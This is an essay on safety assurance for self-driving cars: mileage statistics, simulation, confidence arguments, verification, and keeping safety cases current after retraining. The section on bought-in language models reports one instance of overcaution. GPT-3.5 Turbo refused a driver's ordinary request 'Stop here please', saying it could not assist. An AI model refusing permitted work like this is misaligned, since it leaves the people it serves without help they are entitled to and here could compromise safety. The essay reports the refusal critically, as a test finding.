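If a fleet causes p deaths per mile on average, its chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − p. Its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. Testers who want to claim with confidence C that the rate is below p have to drive so far that a fleet with rate p would have only a 1 − C chance of getting through without a death. Setting e^(−pn) equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives

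n = −ln(1 − C)/p

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the fleet has to cover three times the average distance between deaths.

American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

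| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles needed to show a rate no higher | Miles needed to show a rate 20% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The distances in the last column allow for failures during the test and give testers an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists. The failure-free distances are minimums, since a single death during the test would raise the 275 million miles to about 435 million.

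These distances seemed out of reach in 2016, when Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. By June 2026, Waymo, which grew out of that project, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse. The 95% figure is based on about three crashes, compared with an estimated 58 for human drivers. If that estimate is right, the true reduction is between 85% and 99%, even allowing for the small number of crashes.

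The statistical objection no longer applies to Waymo's fleet for injuries, including serious ones, but it still applies for deaths. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. Its mileage is close to the required 275 million miles, but that requirement assumes no deaths, and Waymo's published totals combine deaths with serious injuries.

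The total also covers many software versions, although the formula assumes a constant rate. It excludes freeways, and according to Quartz (2026), analysts have pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The record is therefore weak evidence about country roads or unmapped towns.

Defenders can reply that a fleet with 95% fewer serious crashes is very unlikely to kill more people than human drivers do. This is reasonable if serious crashes involving driverless cars are not much more likely to be fatal. Waymo has also recreated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

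None of this helps a manufacturer that has no fleet yet. Even the 3.9 million injury-free miles in the table would be hard to achieve. Waymo's cars are involved in about 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, whoever is at fault, so a newcomer with the same crash rate would have only a 7% chance of driving that far without one. Before releasing a new software version, Waymo itself decides whether it is safe enough using a separate set of tests and a safety case rather than its crash record.

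### Combinations nobody has tried

The formula gives every mile the same weight, whether the car is alone on a straight road or at a junction with cyclists, a bus and a broken traffic light. Suppose testers describe a scene by 20 factors, such as the weather, the road layout and where each pedestrian is standing, with five possible values for each. That gives 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, different scenes. At one simulation per second, trying them all would take three million years.

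Nearly all of these scenes would be harmless. Dangerous events are so rare that most driving data contain almost no information about them, and the number of factors makes it hard to work out where to look. Henry Liu and Shuo Feng, who worked on the accelerated-testing study described earlier, named this problem the "curse of rarity" in 2024.

Testers don't need to try every scene, however, because most dangers depend on only a few of the factors. If a crash requires five particular values, a random scene has a 1 in 3,125 chance of containing them all, and 10,000 random scenes would include the combination about three times. If it requires eight, the chance that it appears in 10,000 scenes is under 3%. Search methods such as MLCSHE improve on these odds when they can use near misses to choose which scenes to try next. They have few useful near misses when a crash depends on a long chain of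 events, as in the accident where another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into a robotaxi's lane.

Waymo's record provides a better reply, because its cars drive through complicated scenes every day. At intersections, they had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles where human drivers would have had 404, a reduction of 96%. Rear-end crashes seem much simpler, but the reduction there was only 48%, counting crashes in which another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. Complexity alone evidently doesn't prevent a driving system from performing well, or prevent outsiders from measuring its performance once it is on the road.

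But the calculation with 20 factors assumes that the testers have listed the right ones. Researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems examine this assumption in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023). They adapt a scale with four levels of uncertainty:

1. Chance: the detector misses some pedestrians at random.
2. Precision: the measured miss rate comes from a limited number of images and has a margin of error.
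3. Completeness: the images may not include some kinds of scene.
4. Structure: the engineers may be wrong about which features of a scene matter at all.

More test images narrow the margin of error at the second level, but they don't help with the third if they come from the same streets as before. No calculation from the test results can settle the fourth. The Fraunhofer researchers also argue that urban driving is too complex for anyone to fully describe how often each situation occurs, and the cell-based reliability model would require such a description.

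One proposed solution is to make the task simpler. An engineer who can't completely define a pedestrian could require the system to detect every obstacle, human or not, and the company could restrict where the car operates. This works well for a shuttle on a fixed route. A company that wants to drive through a city centre can limit the speeds and weather conditions its cars drive in, but it can't control who else is on the road.

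### The simulator and the street

Simulators can supply the miles and the rare scenes, but the results show only how the car behaves in the simulator. According to *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, artificial images reduce labelling errors but may not match the real environment closely enough, so some causes of failure may stay hidden until the car is in use.

Real pedestrians vary far more in appearance than SMIRK's three computer figures. A simulated pedestrian also follows a script or a random rule, whereas a real one may hesitate, wave the car on or change their mind halfway across.

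Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, point out that lenses, image filters and buffering process the input before it reaches the network. If these differ between the development setup and the car, the network may have learned to depend on a feature of the setup that the car lacks. Engineers may also shrink a network to fit the car's computer, which can change its outputs.

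A team can check a simulated miss rate against real data, but lower rates take more data to check. Suppose a simulator gives a miss rate of one in a thousand for pedestrians at dusk, and the detector then finds the pedestrian in all of 3,000 real dusk scenes. By the formula above, with scenes in place of miles, the real miss rate is below about one in a thousand with 95% confidence, so the simulated figure was not too optimistic. The same check on a simulated rate of one in a million would need three million real scenes, which is nearly as much real data as the simulator was supposed to save the team from collecting.

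Simulated failures are easier to check than simulated successes. If the car hits a cyclist in the simulator, the team can stage the scene on a test track with a dummy and find out whether the failure is real. Simulation is therefore much better at finding failures than at estimating how rare they are, and the two kinds of result shouldn't carry the same weight in a safety argument. The mismatch between simulation and reality also matters less for a planner, which receives a list of objects and their positions, than for a detector that works on images.

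### From a test score to a safety claim

A pedestrian detector might find 97% of the people in a test set. To use this in a safety argument, an engineer has to claim something else, namely that the detector will meet its safety requirements often enough on the road. Burton and colleagues write the claim as a conditional probability:

P(G | A) > target

Here A stands for the assumptions about the input (for example, that the car is inside its operational design domain), and G stands for the guarantee (for example, that the detector reports every pedestrian of a certain size). The test produces a score on a sample of images. The safety argument must include a reason to believe that P(G | A) is above its target when the score is above some threshold.

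Burton and colleagues call such reasons confidence arguments. They attach them to a safety argument at six points, which they mark with black squares in the GSN diagram. At each point, the engineer has to argue that something is good enough:

- the assumptions about the operational design domain and the neighbouring components
- the performance requirements, given what the whole vehicle needs
- the training process and the choice of model
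- the training data
- the test data
- the results on the test data, as support for the claim.

The engineer has to show that the test images represent conditions on the road and could reveal the faults that matter. The engineer also has to show that the score rises and falls with real performance and stays meaningful when failures have unidentified causes. Burton and colleagues find that ordinary test sets do badly on most of these requirements. An average can hide a systematic weakness, and test images are likely to have the same biases as the training images.

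To illustrate this, Burton and colleagues trained a small network, SqueezeNet, to find pedestrians in street photographs. They looked for feature maps (groups of artificial neurons that respond to one visual pattern anywhere in the image) that reacted mainly to the lower half of the body. Then they covered the lower half of every detected pedestrian in 383 photographs from Munich. The ten feature maps they list were active in 80% to 85% of cases before the change and 5% to 25% after it. They conclude that the network focuses too much on the lower body, and that its predictions alone would not have revealed why it detected someone. Such a focus would be dangerous in a street where parked cars and prams hide people's legs.

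The experiment doesn't quite establish this. Burton and colleagues chose the ten feature maps because those maps respond to the lower body, so a large drop is unsurprising, and other parts of the network may compensate for it. They don't report how many of the covered pedestrians the network missed.

The best reply to this objection is that counting those misses would have been an ordinary black-box test. Looking inside a network can suggest what to test, but a black-box test is still needed to find out whether the weakness matters. Engineers could also have thought of covering people's legs without looking inside the network, since one of the requirements already concerned partly hidden pedestrians. Even so, someone has to choose the tests well and defend the choice, which is most of what a confidence argument requires.

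### Proofs about the network itself

Formal verification uses a network's weights to prove facts about its behaviour instead of sampling that behaviour. Engineers typically take one image, let every pixel vary slightly, and calculate layer by layer what range of values each artificial neuron can take. Suppose a neuron computes 2x − y, and a value above 0.4 means "pedestrian". If x can vary from 0.4 to 0.6 and y from 0.1 to 0.3, the result always lies between 0.5 and 1.1, so no permitted change to the image can stop the neuron from detecting the pedestrian. Testing could not prove this, because it can check only finitely many of the infinitely many inputs the calculation covers.

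Verifying a network gets harder as the network grows. When a neuron's value can be either negative or positive, an exact proof may have to treat the two cases separately. Fifty such neurons can produce 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a quadrillion. Verification tools can skip most of them, but *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) still describes the approach as limited to networks of modest size. The networks that interpret camera images have millions or billions of parameters.

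Even with a faster tool, each proof would cover only small changes to one image. Burton and colleagues judge one such method sound for the images it starts from, but find it unclear how the result relates to performance on the road. A proof that a detector will still find this woman when the image is slightly noisy doesn't cover the man behind her. A proof about all pedestrians would require defining a pedestrian in pixels, which nobody can do.

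### A measured table in place of the network

As a compromise, Watson and colleagues propose treating the perception network as a black box, measuring how often it gives each answer, and analysing the rest of the system exactly. Their main example is TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that uses a camera image of a taxiway to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it is pointing. A controller then steers the aircraft back towards the line.

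The method has four steps:

1. Divide the operating conditions into scenarios, here bright and dark, and the aircraft's possible situations into a small number of states. TaxiNet has 15, from five positions and three headings.
2. For each state and scenario, run the network on images whose true state is known, and count its answers. The counts give a table of probabilities.
3. Combine the table with the rules of the controller and the motion of the aircraft. This gives the probability of moving from any state to any other in one time step.
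4. Calculate the probability that the aircraft gets into an error state, meaning more than 8 metres from the centreline or more than 35 degrees off course.

Step 3 uses the formula

P(s → s′) = Σ α(y | s)

where α(y | s) is the measured probability that the network answers y when the true state is s. The sum includes every answer y that makes the controller steer the aircraft from s to s′.

The network estimated the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. When the aircraft was on the centreline and pointing straight ahead, the network gave the same wrong heading in 621 dark images and the correct heading in 499. The next table gives the highest probability of an error over two stretches of 20 time steps each, if the aircraft has at least a 90% chance of starting on the centreline and pointing straight ahead.

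| Lighting in the two stretches | Probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One table for all images | 30.7% |

The last row gives the probability an engineer would get without separating the images by lighting. It is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. All of these probabilities depend on whether the controller can recover from the network's mistakes, so an engineer couldn't have derived them from an accuracy figure.

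Watson and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the probability of error when conditions change unpredictably. If the probability of an error in one stretch is at most ε, and the aircraft's range of likely positions stays within certain bounds from one stretch to the next, then the probability of an error over k stretches is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, whatever their order. They prove that this holds with ε = 30.6% for any mixture of bright and dark conditions. Over four stretches, the limit is 77%, which is valid but too high to be much use in operating the aircraft.

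The other example is a simulated model race car that navigates with a laser scanner. If the car has at least a 90% chance of starting in the middle of the track and pointing straight ahead, the probability of an error is at most 6.9% over four right turns and 33.8% over four left turns. A developer would learn from this that the left turns need work. The one-off calculations took about 80 seconds for the aircraft and six minutes for the car on an ordinary laptop. The size of the network makes no difference because the analysis uses only the table.

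The method partly addresses the objection that accuracy is not a safety claim, since it converts accuracy into the probability of leaving the taxiway. The objections about sampling still apply, because the table is itself a black-box measurement. If the dark images don't include rain, the table is wrong for a rainy night, and so is the probability calculated from it, even though the calculation is exact.

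The analysis also assumes that the network's output depends only on the current state and lighting, so that a mistake in one image doesn't make a mistake in the next more likely. Suppose a vehicle becomes unsafe only after five wrong outputs in a row, and the network is wrong 10% of the time. If mistakes are independent, the chance that all five outputs in a given run are wrong is 1 in 100,000. But a shadow that causes a mistake in one image will probably still be there in the next. If each mistake has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the probability rises to about 6.6%. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that their models are simplified and advise taking the error probabilities "with a grain of salt".

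Neither example includes another vehicle. Fifteen states are enough for an aircraft alone on a taxiway, and the race car needs about 61,000. A junction with ten other road users, each with a thousand possible combinations of position, speed and direction, would have 10³⁰ states. No team could collect images for every state. An engineer might analyse a small part of the problem this way, such as keeping to a lane or following one car, and use other methods for busy junctions.

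### Models bought from an AI company

All these alternatives require some access or some structure, and a carmaker that buys a general-purpose model from an AI company may have neither. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover examine this situation for large language models that turn a driver's spoken request into a command for the car.

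Carmakers have usually been able to ask how a supplier chose the training data and tested the model. The buyer of a general-purpose language model has no control over either, and the developer didn't build the model for cars. Under AMLAS, the carmaker can define the requirements and test the finished system but can't complete the stages on training data and model learning. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, allow more inspection. Feakins and colleagues still consider them difficult to assure because the range of possible inputs and outputs is enormous and the scope for targeted changes is limited.

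They tested four models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Opus 4.5, in Talk2Drive, an open-source system. A speech-recognition program transcribes what the driver says, and the language model chooses a script for the car to run, such as "stop" or "change lane left". Each model received the same 30 spoken commands, ten each for motorways, junctions and parking. The tests did not use a real car, and newer models now outperform all four.

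One problem was that the models responded slowly. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the fastest, averaging 1.8 seconds from speech to command, while Claude Opus 4.5 took 3.7 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 25 metres in 1.8 seconds and 51 metres in 3.7 seconds. Gemini 3 Flash Preview once took 105 seconds, during which the car would travel nearly 1.5 kilometres.

The models chose the same script as a simple keyword rule in 57% to 70% of cases. Feakins and colleagues stress that this is not an accuracy score, because the rule can be wrong. For example, the rule responds to "Please speed up" by changing to the left lane, and all four models did the same. More worryingly, when the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with that request.

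Other results looked correct for the wrong reason. In the run with GPT-5.2, the speech-recognition program transcribed an English request to leave easily after an event as a Welsh sentence, and the model still chose "exit". When a driver asked Gemini to wait for an oncoming vehicle, the transcript contained only the word "you", and the model chose "stop". A tester who compared only the spoken command with the car's action would have passed both. In the run with Claude Opus 4.5, the transcript of "Slow down and move to the right lane" was empty, and the model changed to the left lane. Although the fault began in the speech recognition, a safe system would have done nothing without a command.

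Feakins and colleagues used the results in a GSN safety argument about delayed steering and marked several of its branches as incomplete, including the one for a safety monitor. They put more weight on choosing a suitable model and monitoring it in operation, because buyers have so little access to the model. Both depend on what the buyer can observe from outside. Unless the AI company shares its own evidence, black-box analysis may be all a carmaker can do with the model itself, despite the objections to it.

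Thirty commands are far too few for a safety claim. Even if a model had handled all of them correctly, the formula from the start of this section would show only that it fails on fewer than about 10% of such commands. The carmaker has more control over what the model may do. It can check the transcript before the model receives it, reject it if it is empty, and use ordinary code for the commands that matter most. The keyword rule, for example, chose "stop" for "Stop here please".

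## Updating the argument when the model or the road changes

A safety case describes one version of a car on one set of roads, but manufacturers soon retrain the learned components on recordings from their fleets and extend the operational design domain to new streets. Supporters of automation argue that it helps most with revising the safety argument, because engineers write the argument once but have to revise it after every change.

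Safety arguments were already hard to update before self-driving cars. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, Kelly and McDermid write that many safety cases leave assumptions and context unrecorded, so engineers have to do a lot of investigating to find out what a change affects. They call this process informal and often subjective.

Safety arguments are harder to update for learned components. *Transfer Assurance*, from the University of York, points out that even a small change in the training data can affect a model unpredictably. Under current practice, a retrained model therefore needs a full assessment and a new safety case. The York researchers want the effort to be proportionate to the change in the model. Since the size of the data change is not a reliable guide, the change in the model's behaviour has to be measured before deciding how much reassessment to do.

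### How a change marks claims as suspect

Change-impact analysis is the search for everything a change affects. Cârlan, Gauerhof and colleagues (2022) partly automate it for learned components in *Automating Safety Argument Change Impact Analysis for Machine Learning Components*, which deals with arguments that the development data are sufficient. Their method starts from a change in the component's input space, the range of inputs it has to handle, and traces the effects to the data sets and performance requirements. It then recommends actions to the safety engineers. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrate the method on a pedestrian detector.

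If an operator extends a daytime service to dusk, the input space includes dim images, so the claim that the data cover the operational design domain may no longer hold. The engineer still has to decide whether to collect more images, restrict the service or argue that the old data are good enough.

Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022), in *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, show how software can do the marking. They tag each piece of evidence and, where possible, turn it into a formula or a measurement. Their example is a factory vehicle whose camera network sometimes causes ghost braking. The original argument treats this as a nuisance rather than a danger. The formula makes the reason explicit: if the vehicle behind is at least its own braking distance away, the two will not collide.

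If the factory buys heavier vehicles that take longer to stop, a search for the tag "braking distance" finds the formula. The program recalculates it and turns the evidence red if it no longer holds. Cheng and colleagues distinguish three outcomes:

1. All the evidence still holds, and the engineer only updates the stored values.
2. Some evidence fails, but more data or better training can restore it.
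3. The argument no longer fits the system, for example because the network now labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes around objects. A person will probably have to restructure it.

They add that engineers may want to repeat some tests even in the first case, because the argument itself may have gaps.

A search that starts from the argument can also miss indirect effects. *Comprehensive Change Impact Analysis Applied to Advanced Automotive Systems*, a paper by Annable, Askarpour and colleagues in the proceedings *Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security* (2024), starts from the system and the engineering process instead. In its example, which has no learned component, designers let an electric car draw more power from its battery. The analysis traces the change through the motor controller to two entries in the hazard analysis. An engineer dismisses one because extra power doesn't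 matter when the fault is too little torque. The change does affect the other entry. If the extra power makes the car harder to control, that hazard's integrity level rises to C and the team has to add fault-injection tests.

Annable and colleagues can't automate the dismissal because it requires understanding the car. They expect the models to take a lot of work to set up, but they expect reuse across a vehicle family to justify that work. Fraunhofer's software institute similarly notes in *ODD Change Management* that, for new roads, engineers first have to model the operational domain, the safety documents and the dependencies between them.

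### One retraining of a parking car's detector

*Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus*, the valet-parking study mentioned earlier, also describes how a program can rebuild part of the argument after a change. The main requirement is that the car not hit a pedestrian while moving. The researchers write the argument as logical rules that list each goal's inputs and supporting reports.

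Suppose these cars keep missing people who crouch beside an open boot. The team adds 5,000 images of crouching people and retrains the detector. The update would then go roughly as follows:

1. The team registers the new data and the new detector, which makes the existing safety case obsolete.
2. The program reopens the detector's goal and the goals beneath it, which cover the data, the model, its verification and its monitoring in operation.
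3. Connected test programs run again and return new reports. If one fails, the program identifies the failed step.
4. The planner and its requirements haven't changed, so the program keeps the planner's old report.
5. The program repeats the simulated driving tests of the whole car if the team has also registered a new version of the car.

The last condition is easy to overlook. In the published rules, the training data are an input to the detector's goal but not to the goals for system testing and monitoring, which depend on the whole car. If someone registers only the new data, the rules do not call for repeating the system tests.

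The paper's example changes the requirements instead. The program always reruns the four goals directly affected, and may skip five others if rerunning those four leaves their inputs unchanged. People still have to validate the rules and judge whether 5,000 images of crouching people are enough. None of these studies measured the hours saved over several releases, so the claim that automation helps most after the first release is plausible but untested.

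### Letting operating data change the argument

A dynamic assurance case also uses data from operation. Engineers attach to each monitored claim a safety performance indicator, which is a measurement with a threshold. A value beyond the threshold counts as evidence against the claim.

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, apply this to a network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. They split confidence in a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. After r successes and s failures,

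belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

The detector found 2,334 of 2,440 cones in tests, which gives a belief of 0.956 and almost no uncertainty. In simulated driving, a monitor then checks ten frames at a time. A frame fails if the detector misses at least half the cones within range.

Simply adding the new counts would hide a problem, because one failed frame in ten would lower the share of successes only from 95.66% to 95.63%. Herd and colleagues therefore add an immediate penalty that moves belief to disbelief, while frames without a failure raise belief slowly.

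The threshold matters more than the arithmetic. A detector that missed 40% of the cones in every frame would never fail the check, so confidence in it would grow. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may need extensive tuning. The published procedure also counts a frame with no cones as a success, so an empty road can raise confidence in a cone detector. The monitor relies on the simulator to identify the cones the detector missed. On a real road, another sensor or a person would have to find them.

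Another limitation of indicators, which Denney and Pai raise in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024), is that a failed indicator suggests which part of the argument may be invalid but not how much the risk has changed.

In *A vision for the dynamic safety assurance of ML-enabled autonomous driving systems*, Belle, Hemmati and Lethbridge argue that GSN needs new elements for monitors and for mechanisms that rearrange the argument as conditions change. They would also explore using language models to write new claims from sensor data, and software that could tell the car to pull over when assurance falls too low. *ACCESS* (2024), a method for building safety-critical systems around their assurance cases, is more cautious. It allows the evaluation to report whether the argument is valid, and the car to act on that report, but the evaluation must not take control.

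Belle and colleagues present a research plan but no results. New symbols for monitors would be useful and fairly easy to add. But if a program writes claims while the car is moving, nobody can review them before the car relies on them.

### The shuttle bus in Shiojiri

*A Case Study of Continuous Assurance Argument for Level 4 Automated Driving*, by Kodama, Matsuno and colleagues, shows how much of this a company has automated on a real route. It describes the safety argument for a shuttle bus that TIER IV, the developer of the open-source driving system Autoware, has tested in the Japanese city of Shiojiri. The bus is meant to reach level 4, at which it drives a limited route without a person ready to take over.

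People built the argument from the company's existing documents. They divided the route of about two kilometres into 32 driving scenes. One scene, a right turn across oncoming traffic into the city hall, combines 43 use cases. For this turn, the bus has to recognise oncoming vehicles 123 metres away, assuming they travel at no more than 60 km/h, although the speed limit is 40.

Only the check on such assumptions is automated. A monitoring system on the roof of the city hall measures traffic speeds, and a prototype program compares them with a condition stored in the GSN diagram. If the condition doesn't hold, the program marks the assumption "Fail". People have to decide how to respond, such as by requiring a longer recognition distance or choosing a different route.

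Monitoring also has to use the right measurement. Kodama and colleagues mention average speed as one value to monitor, but an average of 45 km/h would pass the 60 km/h check even if one car in twenty were doing 65. They also give a recognition distance of 83 metres for a right turn onto private land, based on oncoming traffic at 48 km/h. A car doing 55 would break that assumption and still pass the check.

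According to Fujii's *Safety Evaluation for Level 4 Autonomous Driving*, TIER IV received level 4 approval in October 2024 for some public roads, at up to 35 km/h.

### When a better driver makes a worse car

All these methods depend on identifying which claims a change can affect. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested a connection that is easy to leave out of a safety argument. They trained a neural network to drive in the CARLA simulator and saved it at five stages of training. A separate runtime monitor, which stayed the same throughout, used lidar and conventional software to brake before a collision.

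Each version of the controller drove 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. The controller first drove without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. The researchers then replayed the trip and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before the crash. The monitor's coverage is the share of crashes it prevented.

The table compares the second and fifth versions, the two safest when driving alone. The crash rates are per kilometre.

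| Traffic | Controller alone | Monitor's coverage | Controller with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 pedestrians, 15 vehicles | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

At every level of traffic, the later controller performed better than the earlier one when both ran alone, but worse when both ran with the monitor. With twice as many vehicles, it had 26% fewer crashes alone and 18% more with the monitor.

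An invented example shows how this can happen. A controller gets into 100 dangerous situations. In 80 of them it is too close to a slow car, and the monitor prevents 90% of those crashes. In the other 20, someone steps out from behind a van, and the monitor prevents only 10%. That leaves 26 crashes. Retraining cuts the slow-car situations to 10 but raises the pedestrian situations to 30. The controller now causes 40 dangerous situations instead of 100, but 28 of them end in a crash. If retraining had only removed situations, coverage could still have fallen, but the car would have become safer.

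Terrosi and colleagues don't claim that this is common. Even the best version of their car crashed about once every three and a half kilometres without the monitor, so it was far from a finished product. The setup also prevented the monitor from causing crashes by braking unnecessarily. They give no margins of error, and with at most 600 crashes per version at each level of traffic, the 4% increase in the first row could easily be chance, though the fall in coverage is much too large to be.

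The fall in coverage also undermines a common shortcut in safety arguments. An engineer might measure the monitor's coverage once and multiply the share of crashes it fails to prevent by each new controller's crash rate. For the later version, this would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre over the four levels of traffic, 39% below the simulated rate of 0.174.

After a controller update, a tool that rechecks only the changed component would retest the controller, find an improvement and wrongly keep the monitor's old report. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers have to assess the controller and monitor together after every change. A change-impact tool can prompt this if the monitor's coverage claim lists the controller's version as an input, but an engineer has to know to include it.

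### Reading only what the tool flags

Engineers may never carefully reread a safety argument that updates automatically. Earlier objections to language-model drafts were about engineers checking the text too lightly, but here they might not open it at all. The diagram would stay green from one release to the next, and a new employee might approve it without having followed the reasoning.

Defenders reply that people need to review only the flagged claims, which could save a lot of time. If an argument has 500 claims and each takes 15 minutes to review, a full review takes 125 hours. If a tool flags 40 of them, the review takes ten hours, which a team could manage every month. Without the tool, the team would probably not review all 500 claims anyway.

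Flagging the parts of a safety argument that a change affects helps only if the flags are accurate. Annable and colleagues warn that change-impact analyses are notorious for false alarms, which affect how people treat the results. An engineer who has dismissed thirty false alarms may also dismiss a flag that matters. More detail in the models used for the analysis reduces these errors, but people have to supply that detail, and no tool can flag a claim that is missing from the argument.

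A tool that checks each release against fixed limits can also miss gradual change. Suppose a detector misses 3.2% of nearby pedestrians, the limit is 7%, and each retraining adds 0.3 percentage points to the miss rate. After twelve retrainings the miss rate is 6.8%. The tool has never flagged the claim, although the detector now misses more than twice as many pedestrians. Comparing each release with the last version whose safety argument someone read in full would reveal the trend.

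Manufacturers could also have engineers reread a random sample of the unflagged claims. If five of the 460 unflagged claims are out of date, rereading 46 gives about a 41% chance of finding at least one. With a fresh sample at each of three releases, the chance rises to about 79%. Each sample would take less than twelve hours, and an out-of-date claim in it would point to a link missing from the tool.
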